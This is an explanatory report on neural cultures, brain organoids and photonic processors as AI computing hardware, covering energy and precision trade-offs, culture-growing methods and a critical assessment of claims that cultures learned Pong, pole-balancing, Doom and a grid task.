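# Biological organoids and photonic chips as computing hardware for AI: what they can do, how to check the claims, and what they mean for oversight

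## What AI systems need from a computer

Biological computing and photonic computing are two ways of doing AI work on something other than an ordinary digital processor. In biological computing, researchers grow living neurons in a dish, called a neural culture, on an electrode array, a chip with many small electrodes that stimulate the cells and record their electrical activity. In photonic computing, a photonic processor performs arithmetic with light. The term "unconventional hardware" covers both, along with the ordinary electronics they depend on. Photonic computing is much further along. *A New Kind of Computer*, from the US chip company Lightmatter, describes a photonic processor that ran standard language and image-recognition networks, while neural cultures are still at simple tasks such as steering the paddle in a video game. An ordinary processor running AI mostly does multiplication,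 and judging either alternative takes some knowledge of that work.

### Layers, weights and training

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of numbers (a matrix) and puts the result through a simple nonlinear step. The numbers in the table are the weights, and they store what the network has learned. Here is a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

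$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first output is 1×2 + (−2)×3 = −4, and the second is 3×2 + 1×3 = 9. A common nonlinear step replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so the layer passes on (0, 9). The network needs a nonlinear step because multiplying by one matrix and then by another gives the same result as multiplying by a single combined matrix. Without nonlinear steps between them, a hundred layers could do nothing that one layer can't.

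Training sets the weights. Suppose the second output should have been 10. The training program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, in proportion to the input that the weight multiplied. With a step size of 0.01, the second row of the matrix moves from (3, 1) to (3.02, 1.03), and the output rises from 9 to 9.13. In a network with many layers, the program calculates the adjustments backwards from the last layer to the first, and it repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Inference means using the trained network, with the weights fixed and the data moving only forward.

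Large language models work the same way at a much larger scale. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter by Jacob Austin and colleagues in Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a deep learning model as effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single multiplication or addition of numbers that are each stored with their own scale. The small layer above took four multiplications and two additions, or six FLOPs. The usual rule of thumb of two FLOPs per weight gives eight, but the difference is negligible for large matrices.

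The same rule gives the computation a whole model needs. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from *How To Scale Your Model*, puts inference at about two FLOPs per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) and training at about six, because the backward pass takes twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass. The rule leaves out comparing tokens with one another, which takes a lot of computation only for very long texts. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion FLOPs to produce one token. Training it on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOPs. Some AI laws set thresholds for total training FLOPs.

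### What a GPU provides

Most of this work runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips with thousands of small arithmetic circuits that work at the same time. NVIDIA, the largest seller, rates its current Rubin GPU at 17.5 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The chip's 288 gigabytes of fast memory can deliver 19.2 terabytes of data per second.

Memory matters as much as arithmetic. If the model with 100 billion weights stores each weight in 8 bits, or one byte, the GPU has to read all 100 gigabytes to produce one token for one user. That takes about 5.2 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.011 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by processing many requests together, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for many tokens. How To Scale Your Model estimates that arithmetic takes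 as long as reading the weights when a slightly older chip processes roughly 240 to 300 tokens together. Rubin's figures give about 450.

This weakens the case for hardware sold on faster multiplication, because in the single-user case even instant multiplication would save almost no time. Lightmatter concedes that even if the computing units used almost no energy, the energy needed to move data would still limit the whole machine.

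Digital arithmetic is also exact, in the sense that multiplying the same two numbers always gives the same rounded answer. The weights are stored in a file, so whoever holds it can load it onto ten thousand other GPUs, restore it after a crash, or give a copy to an inspector. A neural culture has neither property. Whatever it has learned is held in the physical connections between particular cells and is lost when they die. *Brain Organoid Computing* (Talavera and Ulmann, 2025) uses the term "mortal computers" for systems like this, whose hardware and software are inseparable. Lightmatter's photonic processor keeps ordinary electronic memory, so its weights are easy to copy, but exactness is harder to achieve.

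### Precision, and analogue versus digital

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses for each number. Eight bits can distinguish 256 values, and four bits only 16. Neural networks tolerate low precision well, and it makes operations faster and less energy-intensive. Rubin's rated speed is 4 quadrillion operations per second at 16 bits, 17.5 quadrillion at 8 bits and 35 quadrillion at 4 bits. The trade publication The Next Platform wrote that the energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, so that going from 32 bits to 8 made chips 16 times as efficient.

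A digital computer stores a number as a pattern of ones and zeros, and its circuits keep restoring each signal to a clean one or zero, so small disturbances don't build up. An analogue computer represents a number by the size of a physical quantity, such as a voltage or the brightness of a beam of light, and uses physical effects to do arithmetic. For example, the current through a resistor equals the voltage multiplied by the resistor's conductance, and currents that meet in one wire add up. Matrix multiplication requires only these two operations, multiplication and addition. However, random fluctuations change the answer slightly, and components drift as they warm up. The machine also needs converters to turn digital numbers into analogue signals and back, which take additional energy and time.

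Extra precision is the biggest problem for analogue machines, because each added bit doubles the number of levels the hardware has to tell apart. Lightmatter states that the energy used by photonic computation grows exponentially with precision, and in some cases faster. This is much steeper than for digital chips, where energy use grows with the square of the precision. The difference explains why interest in analogue machines has revived now. They had little chance of competing with digital chips when AI needed 32-bit numbers, but they could plausibly compete at 4 bits.

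### TOPS per watt

Hardware makers often summarize all this in one figure, TOPS per watt, which means trillions of operations per second for each watt of power. Semiconductor Engineering's *One More Time* explains that a multiplication and an addition each count as one operation, and that the numbers may be 4-bit, 8-bit or 16-bit. Since a watt is a joule per second, one TOPS per watt means a trillion operations per joule.

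TOPS per watt is easy to misuse. Sze, Chen and colleagues (2020) headed their tutorial, *How to Evaluate Deep Neural Network Processors*, with the warning that TOPS per watt alone is "considered harmful". To show why, the table divides NVIDIA's peak speeds by its power ratings for Rubin and the earlier B200. NVIDIA lists the B200's 8-bit speed with "sparsity", a shortcut that skips weights equal to zero, so the table uses half the listed number.

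| Hardware, and how much of it counts | Precision | TOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|
| One B200 GPU at 1,000 watts | 8 bits | 4.5 |
| Server with eight B200 GPUs at 14.3 kilowatts | 8 bits | 2.5 |
| 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs | 16 bits | 1.6 |
| The same site | 8 bits | 7 |
| The same site | 4 bits | 14 |

The first two rows describe identical chips, but the figure drops by almost half because NVIDIA's power rating for the server also includes the processors, networking and other parts around the GPUs. The last three rows describe the same site and differ only in precision, but the figure changes almost ninefold. Comparing a 4-bit photonic core, without its lasers and converters, with a whole 16-bit server can therefore produce a very large ratio even without any technical advance. These figures also assume peak speeds, and *How To Scale Your Model* reports that the B200 and the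 older H100 usually reach only 80–85% of peak.

### Neurons, flat cultures and organoids

A biological neuron is a cell that collects electrical signals from other cells. When its voltage passes a threshold, it fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second, which travels down a long fibre to other neurons. The junction where one neuron passes its signal to the next is a synapse. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with activity, which biologists call plasticity. Synaptic strengths are a rough counterpart to the weights of an artificial network, but the cells adjust them locally, with no training program that computes an error for each. The same neurons also store information and compute, with no separate memory. Talavera and Ulmann note that neurons work mainly when spikes arrive, which saves energy, and that they also fire spontaneously, which makes their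 output noisy.

Researchers grow neurons for computing as flat cultures or as organoids. To make a flat culture, they separate the cells and spread them in a thin layer over electrodes, so that most cells lie close to an electrode. An organoid is a three-dimensional ball of tissue that grows from stem cells and reproduces some features of an organ. A brain organoid contains several cell types and some of the brain's structure, but it has no blood supply, so its cells run short of oxygen and the tissue eventually starts to die. *Computing inspired by the brain* (Brown and Varghese, 2026) calls computing with such tissue "organoid intelligence".

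People often confuse flat cultures with brain organoids. The best-known game-playing results, including the one in which neurons controlled the paddle in Pong, came from flat cultures, but Talavera and Ulmann cite the Pong experiment as showing that brain organoids can learn. A result from one form is weak evidence about the other, because the cells are arranged differently and electrodes can't reach them equally well.

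### Why people look beyond the GPU

The first reason to consider new computing hardware is electricity use. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), and the agency expects about 950 in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity demand. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but total demand is still rising because usage is growing fast. Newer uses such as video generation and AI agents can also take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer.

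For decades, chips improved mostly through shrinking transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, but most of the recent gain has come from other changes. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) breaks down a 5,000-fold rise in the inference speed of NVIDIA's chips over 12 years. Smaller transistors contributed a factor of about 3, coarser number formats about 32, instructions that carry out a whole block of matrix arithmetic at once about 12.5, and sparsity and larger chips about 2 each. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* lists heat among the physical limits on further shrinking. Lightmatter argues that the old scaling laws have "effectively stalled" for a given area of silicon.

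Lightmatter sells an alternative, and buyers can keep getting better chips even if transistors stall. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Its *AI energy use* puts the yearly improvement in energy efficiency at roughly 40%. At that rate, a new machine that uses a tenth of a GPU's energy today would lose its lead in just under seven years if its own efficiency didn't improve.

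Some of the gains in Dally's list can't happen twice, though. Number formats have already gone from 32 bits to 4, and The Next Platform reported Dally's view that accuracy mostly starts to decline with fewer than 4 bits. Dally still expects another tenfold gain from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. Much of the case for photonic processors depends on whether GPU gains slow before a rival matures, which is still unknown.

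The case for computing with neurons starts from the brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Talavera and Ulmann compare it with Frontier, a supercomputer that draws 24.6 megawatts, and conclude that the brain is a thousand to a million times more efficient. This conclusion is uncertain because it relies on estimates of the brain's FLOPs that differ a thousandfold. A brain also has around 10¹¹ cells, while the organoids they describe have at most about 10⁵. The comparison is a reason to research neural tissue, but it does not measure the efficiency of any existing computer made from it.

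### What to ask of any such machine

Five questions help assess most claims about unconventional hardware. They are best asked in this order, because the later answers mean little without the earlier ones. For example, if the neurons in a system contributed nothing to the computation, the system's energy figure is really that of the computer connected to them.

1. **What did the unconventional part do?** A photonic core may have done every matrix multiplication in a network, or only those in one layer. A neural culture may have learned a task, or it may only have passed on a signal that already contained the answer.
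2. **What did the ordinary electronics do?** In a photonic system they usually handle memory, control and conversion, and often the nonlinear steps. Around a neural culture they run the encoder, which turns task data into stimulation, and the decoder, which turns recorded activity into an output. A clever decoder can do most of the work.
3. **Against which baseline?** For a photonic processor, the fair rival is a current GPU on the same task at the same precision. For a culture, it may be a very small program on a cheap laptop.
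4. **At what total cost?** The count has to include lasers, converters, cooling, the incubator and the host computer, and it has to cover time as well as energy.
5. **Which rules apply?** A law that counts training FLOPs has no obvious way to count the work of a living cell, while human neurons bring in rules on donor consent that no GPU has ever had to meet.

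## Growing neurons on electrodes and connecting them to a computer

A neural culture takes about three months to grow from stem cells, and software then has to translate between the cells and the task. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole procedure for a project by the Australian company Cortical Labs and Honda's European research institute. The cultures controlled a simulated agent that searched for food on a six-by-six grid, guided by a signal that imitates a smell.

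### From donor cells to a working culture

The neurons are grown from the skin or blood cells of adult donors, whose consent raises separate questions. Scientists bathe these cells in chemical factors that return them to a stem-cell state, from which they can become almost any type of cell (Spichak, 2026, *Biocomputing*). A stem cell line keeps dividing, so one donation can supply many cultures. Zhou and colleagues used two such lines.

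The next step, differentiation, turns stem cells into neurons. The team used chemicals that block particular signalling pathways to steer the cells into becoming neurons of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. A separate method produced neurons of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. The team froze the cortical cells after 30 days and the hippocampal cells after 40, so they could grow large batches and thaw some when needed. They used a thawed batch only if more than 90% of its cells were alive.

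To put the neurons on the chip, a step called plating, the team coated a 60-electrode array with two substances that help neurons stick, then added 100,000 cortical and 100,000 hippocampal neurons in a five-microlitre drop. Some chips already carried a layer of astrocytes, cells that support neurons in the brain. Others had a silicone ring around the electrodes, and some later cultures contained only cortical neurons. After a week, a one-day drug treatment stopped any cells that were still dividing. The cultures then matured at body temperature until day 60 after plating, while staff replaced half of the nutrient liquid three times a week.

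The array records only part of the culture's activity. *Long-Term Dynamical Constraints on Pharmacologically Evoked Potentiation Imply Activity Conservation* describes an array from the same manufacturer with 59 working electrodes and one reference electrode, each 30 micrometres wide and 200 micrometres from the next. Such a chip with 200,000 neurons on it has about 3,400 neurons for every working electrode.

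### Stimulation, spikes and feedback

In the grid task, the encoder receives one number, x, for the direction in which the smell is strongest. It converts the number into a stimulation frequency between a chosen minimum and maximum:

$$F(x) = F_{\min} + (F_{\max} - F_{\min})\,\frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Sensor readings range from −1 to 1. With limits of 4 Hz and 40 Hz, a reading of 0 gives 4 + 36 × ½ = 22 pulses per second. The last column of the table shows how many pulses the culture receives in two seconds of stimulation.

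| Smell is strongest | x | Frequency | Pulses in two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the left | −1 | 4 Hz | 8 |
| Straight ahead | 0 | 22 Hz | 44 |
| To the right or behind | 1 | 40 Hz | 80 |

Each pulse pushes a current of about 2.5 microamps one way for 40 or 80 microseconds and then the same amount back, so no net charge builds up. All the electrodes in the input region deliver the same pulses at the same moment, and only the frequency of the pulses encodes the direction.

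The electrodes also record voltages, and software has to pick out the spikes from the noise. The CL1, the Cortical Labs machine that housed these cultures, does this on board. *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (Jordan, Kutter and colleagues, 2024) gives the full rule used by the Swiss company FinalSpark. Its system samples each electrode 30,000 times a second and calculates the standard deviation of the voltage in 30-millisecond windows. It then sets the threshold at six times the median of 101 of these values. If the median is 3 microvolts, anything above 18 microvolts counts as a spike. Using the median keeps a few windows full of spikes from raising the threshold, as they would with an average. The stimulation pulse also disturbs the recording, so the system can wait 10 milliseconds before it starts counting.

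To decode the spikes, Zhou and colleagues assigned a region of the array to each of three actions: move forward, turn left and turn right. Before each episode, the decoder measures each region's normal activity over 60 interactions. It then picks the region whose activity rises most relative to that baseline. For example, it picks a region that fires 24 spikes instead of its usual 12 over one that fires its usual 50. Without this correction, the most active region would determine nearly every move.

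The culture received feedback after each move. If the agent reached food or the smell grew stronger, the culture received five short bursts of pulses at 100 Hz. If the agent hit a wall or made no progress, it received random pulses on randomly chosen electrodes. This method comes from *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, the 2022 paper on the Pong experiment. In theory, neurons adjust their activity to make their input more predictable, so a regular pattern should reinforce whatever they just did and random pulses should push them to change. Feedback lasted twice as long as the stimulation before it. With the best settings, a single move took 6 to 12 seconds.

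Finding those settings took far more work than the loop itself. Talavera and Ulmann note in their overview that no general method exists for reliable input and output with organoids, and flat cultures have a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues tried 1,296 combinations of frequency, current, pulse width and timing over about 4,000 hours and found 12 that consistently beat their baselines. They varied only the encoder's settings, so better combinations may exist with a different decoder or kind of feedback. They kept the encoder, decoder and feedback rule fixed within each trial, so only the cells could adapt.

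### Flat layer or organoid, few electrodes or many

A flat layer of neurons fits a flat chip better than an organoid does. The 2026 review *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control* warns that an organoid on a flat array gives less stable recordings, and that the poor fit can put mechanical stress on the tissue. Flexible electrodes that wrap around an organoid or grow into it may solve this. The argument for organoids is that their three-dimensional networks respond in more complex, nonlinear ways than flat layers do, and that they can mature for longer alongside several kinds of support cells.

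Complex tissue doesn't guarantee a complex response, though. In *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids*, Nadimi, Gogineni and colleagues (2026) found that each pulse set off a burst across the whole network. Distant electrodes peaked at the same time as near ones, whereas the team had expected activity to spread outwards from the point of stimulation. A decoder that compares regions would get little information from such a burst. However, the nominal current was 40 times what Zhou and colleagues settled on, and the pulses were at least five times as long, so gentler stimulation might produce a more local response.

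The number of electrodes varies even more than the shape of the tissue. FinalSpark places 8 under each organoid, the CL1 has 59, and Nadimi and colleagues used 4,096. A large array shows where activity happens and how much of the tissue takes part, but it produces a lot of data. The 4,096-electrode array took about 81 million voltage samples a second, against roughly one million for a FinalSpark array with four organoids. Experiments with many electrodes also still need repetition. Ten pulses per session weren't enough for Nadimi and colleagues to reliably estimate which electrodes were functionally connected. Cortical Labs used high-density arrays for Pong, then chose a much sparser one for its commercial product.

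### Electrical or chemical feedback

Electrical feedback needs no extra equipment, and software can aim it at particular electrodes. But the culture receives reward and task data through the same channel. In the grid experiment, feedback pulses also had the same current and width as the input pulses, so Zhou and colleagues couldn't optimize the two separately.

FinalSpark has tried dopamine, which the brain uses in its reward system. Jordan and colleagues added dopamine to the nutrient liquid in a "caged" form, locked inside a molecule that breaks open under ultraviolet light. They stimulated an organoid 240 times over five hours and switched on the light when the same stimulation produced more spikes than before. The number of spikes generally rose. The company says that this single experiment can't show that dopamine was the cause, and an organoid's activity also changes without any reward.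 *These Living Computers Are Made from Human Neurons*, a Scientific American article, describes dopamine and electrical stimulation as training the organoids, but the published experiment shows only that the equipment works.

### The two commercial platforms

Cortical Labs sells the CL1 as a self-contained box with one culture chip, life support and a computer, and promises that it will keep neurons alive for up to six months. The built-in life support doesn't always replace a technician. In the grid experiment, staff changed the liquid by hand every day for three of the four groups of cultures and used the CL1 as a small incubator. The fourth group relied on the CL1's pump.

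The company's product page has a "Buy Now" button but no price. Jacobs's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* reports a price of about $35,000 for one unit and $20,000 each in a rack of 30, or $600,000 for the rack. Spichak adds that buyers grow the cells themselves, so they also need a cell-culture laboratory. Customers can instead pay Cortical Labs to run the whole experiment, or they can rent a culture remotely. Cortical Labs' *Cortical Cloud* lets registered users run Python code on CL1s from a browser, but it also lists no price. TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells* reports a price of $300 a week.

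The market is still small. *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak! Beyin hücreleri*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit, reports Cortical Labs' count of about 40 owners and paying remote users, with 4,000 people on a waiting list. The company has also begun to combine machines. *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a system called HIVE that links 15 of them.

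FinalSpark rents out organoids and keeps the hardware in Switzerland. It starts from a commercial line of neural stem cells, which form balls about half a millimetre wide on a slowly rotating shaker. After about 12 weeks, staff place four on each array. The organoids sit on a porous membrane with nutrient liquid flowing underneath and moist air above, which makes them less likely to come loose than if they were submerged.

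FinalSpark currently offers a shared plan for one user and a dedicated plan for several, each with four organoids, without listing prices. Another version of its access page lists university prices starting at $1,000 a month, plus a $1,000 set-up fee, with free access for selected projects and individual quotes for industry. Scientific American reported a price of $500 a month in 2024. Because these figures differ, anyone planning a budget should ask for a quote.

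Reports also differ on how long the organoids last. Scientific American gave an average of around 100 days, but Jordan and colleagues describe 100 days as the best case on the array. Their other figures suggest a much shorter average. They replaced the organoids on an array more than 250 times in four years, so even if all four of their arrays had run throughout, each set would have lasted an average of about 23 days. That average includes early organoids that died within hours, and some replacements may have had other causes.

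Being on an electrode array seems to limit how long organoids live, since they can survive far longer elsewhere. Tangermann (2026), in *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter*, reports on a team that kept some alive for five years.

### How cultures go wrong

Neuron cultures differ even when they are grown with the same recipe. Zhou and colleagues first put the input and output regions on opposite sides of the chip, but found that neurons covered some areas better than others. They then moved the input to the centre, at an equal distance from all three output regions. They also tested each setting on several cultures at once and combined the scores, because a setting that works on one culture may not work on others. FinalSpark's engineers search for usable electrodes on each organoid. One search tested 342 combinations of electrodes and settings for 15 seconds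 each, which took nearly an hour and a half. The program chose at random whether to stimulate or only record, so that the engineers could tell evoked spikes from spontaneous ones.

Jordan and colleagues found that an organoid's spontaneous activity changes over its life and that its cells need more and more current to fire, possibly because support cells grow around the electrodes. A fixed stimulation setting will therefore slowly stop working. Earlier stimulation can also affect later responses. Zhou and colleagues left only two minutes between trials and couldn't rule out that one setting affected the results of the next.

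Repeated stimulation can also reduce an organoid's response. Nadimi and colleagues gave two organoids ten pulses a day on days 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. On day 4 nearly every electrode on the array registered a response, but by day 7 only about 10% did. A third organoid of the same age, first stimulated on day 7, responded on 93% of the array, so age doesn't explain the drop.

Measuring only the first pulse of each day could miss this decline. In one of the affected organoids, that pulse still evoked about 37,000 spikes on day 7, compared with 50,000 on day 1, while the average over the session fell from 32,000 to 8,500. The evidence is thin, with only three organoids and one control, and one organoid's results varied widely between days. Nobody yet knows whether rest would restore the response. Still, anyone who runs a culture for days should track the whole session and keep an unstimulated culture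 for comparison.

Some apparent changes come from the recording software. Nadimi and colleagues found that a wrong default sampling rate shifted spikes by up to tens of seconds relative to the pulses, enough to create a false pattern or hide a real one.

Contamination and dying tissue are easier to see. FinalSpark keeps a camera under each array, and a dye in the liquid changes colour when the acidity changes. Operators can also see when an organoid has moved, but automatic alarms cover only bubbles and overflows. The company logs each time someone opens the incubator door, because opening it disturbs the measurements.

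When an organoid dies, FinalSpark can replace it with a mature spare, with about an hour of downtime. A new flat culture needs another 60 days on the chip, even when grown from frozen neurons. Anything the old cells learned is lost, but the encoder settings can be reused. Zhou and colleagues applied their best settings to different cultures and saw learning again.

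## Testing whether a neural culture has learned

A culture's score in a game can rise during a session even if the cells haven't learned anything. The software around them may have adapted, the cells' activity may have drifted in a way that happens to raise the score, or the researchers may have selected runs that went well by chance. To claim learning, a team has to show that the cells themselves changed, that feedback caused the change, and that the change improved their performance.

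A rising score is weak evidence of learning, even in an experiment without obvious mistakes. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues cite work in which a non-living hydrogel replaced the neurons in Pong and also appeared to learn.

### What each control rules out

| Control | What the researchers do | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No cells | Run the game on an array that holds only nutrient liquid | Stimulation pulses that leak straight into the recording and produce the right moves |
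| No feedback | Let live cultures play without signals for good and bad moves | Improvement from drift, or from stimulation alone |
| Shuffled decoding | Assign the output regions to different actions | A score that doesn't depend on which region fires |
| Replayed spontaneous activity | Give the decoder a recording of cells that had no task | A score that ordinary background firing can reach |
| Fresh cultures | Fix the settings in advance, then test them on new cells | Settings that suit one culture or one lucky run |
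| Software learner | Give a program the same number of moves | Mistaking an easy task for an impressive learner |

A culture that only relays a signal is the hardest to distinguish from one that has learned. Suppose a pulse on the left of the array makes nearby neurons fire, and the decoder translates firing on the left into "turn left". If the encoder always puts the pulse on the correct side, the culture plays perfectly from the first move. It outperforms an empty array, random spikes and any recording, even though its cells haven't changed.

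To tell whether a culture is learning or only relaying signals, researchers have to hold the encoder and decoder fixed and compare improvement over time with and without meaningful feedback. In the strictest version, two cultures receive the same feedback pulses, but only one culture's activity affects which pulses come next.

### Pong with DishBrain

According to *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, early attempts at goal-directed behaviour in a dish were too fragile or too poorly described to support a conclusion. The 2022 Pong experiment used far more controls. In its system, DishBrain, eight electrodes signalled the ball's position, and firing in separate regions moved the paddle up or down. The culture received a predictable burst lasting a tenth of a second after a hit and four seconds of random pulses after a miss.

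*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* covers 399 sessions in its main comparison:

| What moved the paddle | Sessions | Independent samples |
|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138 | 11 cultures |
| Mouse neurons | 101 | 9 cultures |
| An array with liquid but no cells | 80 | 6 arrays |
| Live cultures that received no information about the ball | 42 | 20 cultures |
| Random noise generated in software | 38 | 3 random seeds |

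The team measured average rally length, in hits per miss, and compared the first 5 minutes of each session with the following 15. Rallies grew significantly longer only for the human and mouse neurons that received the ball's position. Kidney cells, which don't fire spikes, did not improve. The paddle driven by software noise moved more than any other and played no better, so extra movement can't explain the gain.

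A second experiment, with 486 sessions, tested the feedback itself by comparing three versions of the game. In the first, cultures received the normal signals. In the second, the software replaced the signals with silence of the same length, and after a miss the ball restarted in a random direction. In the third, a missed ball bounced and play continued. Only the cultures with normal feedback improved over time. This is the best evidence in the paper, but the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of feedback, because removing the restart also changes the game. The team also concedes that the pattern of stimulation differed between its control experiments.

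The size of the effect is harder to judge. The human cultures began significantly below the empty arrays, so part of their gain only closed that gap. They finished above every control group on average rally length, but on long rallies they finished above only the software noise, not the empty arrays or the cultures that got no ball information.

The paper's p-value for the human cultures, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, also overstates the certainty. A p-value is the chance of seeing an improvement at least this large if nothing had really changed. This one was calculated as if the 138 sessions were independent samples, but they came from 11 cultures, and sessions from the same culture tend to be similar.

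The team found no robust improvement from one session to the next over several days, and the cultures seemed to lose whatever they had learned between sessions.

### Balancing a pole with mouse organoids

A group at the University of California, Santa Cruz used organoids grown from mouse stem cells, rather than flat cultures, for a task that requires constant control. A simulated pole on a cart starts to topple, and the controller has to keep pushing the cart left or right to hold the pole up. The study appeared in Cell Reports in 2026, but most of the detail below comes from a December 2024 preprint.

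The team first recorded each organoid to find individual neurons. It then sent 50 pulses to each neuron and measured which others fired within about 10 milliseconds. Based on these measurements, the team chose two input neurons and two output neurons, preferring pairs with a strong direct link. When the pole was upright, each input neuron received about 1.1 pulses a second. When it leaned 16 degrees, one received 8.9 and the other 0.8. Software compared the firing of the two output neurons every 200 or 300 milliseconds and pushed the cart accordingly. The attempt ended if the pole leaned more than 16 degrees.

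Feedback came only between attempts, and only when the last 5 attempts were shorter on average than the last 20. The team compared three rules. Under the first, the organoid received no feedback. Under the second, it received a short burst of pulses through five training neurons chosen at random. Under the third, the adaptive rule, a small reinforcement learning program chose two training neurons to stimulate, favouring choices that had preceded longer attempts. For example, if a choice had a value of 10 and the pole then stayed up for 20 seconds, its value rose by 0.3 × (20 − 10), to 13, and the program became more likely to pick it again.

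Training ran in 15-minute cycles with 45 minutes of rest between them. A cycle counted as proficient if the organoid's 90th-percentile attempt lasted longer than 20.5 seconds. The best of the simulated random controllers passed that mark only 1% of the time.

| Feedback | Cycles | Proficient cycles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 3 | 2.3% |
| Random | 68 | 3 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with other rules | 92 | 21 | 22.8% |
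| Adaptive only, throughout the experiment | 141 | 64 | 45.4% |

The headline comparison in UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) is between 46% in experiments that used only adaptive feedback and 4.5% in random cycles from experiments that switched between rules. The adaptive-only experiments may simply have had better organoids or chosen neurons. Comparing cycles from the same kind of experiment is fairer, and still shows a large, fivefold difference (22.8% against 4.4%).

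Even this comparison changes two things at once, since random feedback went to five neurons and adaptive feedback to two. Stimulating two neurons may work better than stimulating five, however they are chosen. Stimulating random pairs would have tested that, and so would replaying one organoid's sequence of adaptive pulses to another.

The team also replaced the input and output neurons if no attempt in the first cycle lasted longer than 10 seconds. This raises the success rates without obviously favouring one kind of feedback over another, but the 46% success rate therefore applies to organoids with hand-picked neurons that had already passed a test. The strength of the direct links between neurons, measured before training, accounted for about 45% of the variation in the experiments' best scores.

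As with Pong, there are fewer independent samples than there appear to be. The preprint describes 16 organoids. The data record for the final study, *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* (Robbins, 2025), lists 19 organoids and 432 cycles, which matches the total number of cycles in the table. Performance rose and fell over several hours, so neighbouring cycles weren't independent either.

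The program, not the organoid, did the searching and stored which pulses had worked. But it did not control the cart directly, and the rule for turning spikes into pushes stayed the same, so any improvement in balancing had to come through a change in the tissue. Ash Robbins, who led the work, described it as moving an organoid from one state to another that the team was aiming for, which seems about right. The change was brief, with performance back at its starting level after the 45-minute rest.

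### Doom on the CL1

In early 2026, Cortical Labs released a video of 200,000 human neurons on a CL1 controlling the player in Doom, a 1993 shooting game in which the player walks through corridors and fights enemies. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* describes the play as clumsy, with frequent deaths. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, paired the neurons with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm at a hackathon that the company organized with Stanford University.

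This set-up differs from the Pong and pole experiments because the software between the game and the cells was learning. By default, Cole's program trains both the decoder and the encoder, a neural network that sets the frequency and strength of the stimulation based on the game. Either network could learn to play Doom with almost no contribution from the cells.

Cole knew this. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, quotes a warning from the project's documentation that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning the part of a network that chooses the actions. For the video, Cole used a restricted decoder that gives each action a score:

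$$\text{score}_a = \sum_i w_{a,i}\, s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the spike activity in channel $i$, and $w_{a,i}$ is the weight connecting that channel to action $a$. The formula has no constant term that could bias the decoder toward an action regardless of what the cells do.

In *doom-neuron*, Cole then replaced the real spikes with zeros or with random numbers. Learning stopped in both cases, and Cole concluded that the CL1 was doing the learning. That conclusion goes too far. If every $s_i$ is zero, every action scores zero whatever the weights are, so learning had to stop. Random spikes contain no information about the game, so no decoder could have learned from them either.

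Both tests show that information about the game passes through the cells, but not that the cells changed. Suppose the encoder learns to send a strong pulse to electrode 12 when an enemy is on the left, the neurons there fire as they always do, and the decoder learns to translate their firing into "turn left". The hybrid would improve and both of Cole's tests would come out as reported, even though all the learning was in the software.

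These tests don't show how much of the learning happened in the software, which could be all of it. Scientific American reports that the hybrid beat the algorithm running alone, but it gives no figures, and a culture that never changed could also help by transforming the signal in a useful way. A better test would freeze the encoder and decoder partway through training and keep sending feedback to the cells. If the score kept rising, but did not rise in a culture given another culture's feedback, the cells would be responsible for the improvement.

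The strongest description of the Doom result may actually refer to an earlier experiment with Pong. Scientific American applies the phrase "adaptive, real-time goal-directed learning", from Cortical Labs' chief scientific officer Brett Kagan, to the Doom demonstration. In Futurism's *This is Your Brain Playing Doom*, Kagan uses nearly the same words about the Pong experiment, then explains why Doom is harder.

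### The grid-world study

The grid-world study avoids the main problem with Doom, because only the cells could adapt during a trial. Its main weakness is that Zhou and colleagues tried a great many settings and reported the best.

The team tested the settings in two stages. It first tried 1,296 settings on 16 cultures, with a single 30-move episode for each setting, and used the results to narrow them to 64. It then tested those 64 on 10 other cultures, with four repeats of each setting. Five of these cultures played one episode of 150 moves, and the other five played five episodes of 30 moves with two-minute rests. The team kept 12 of the 64 settings.

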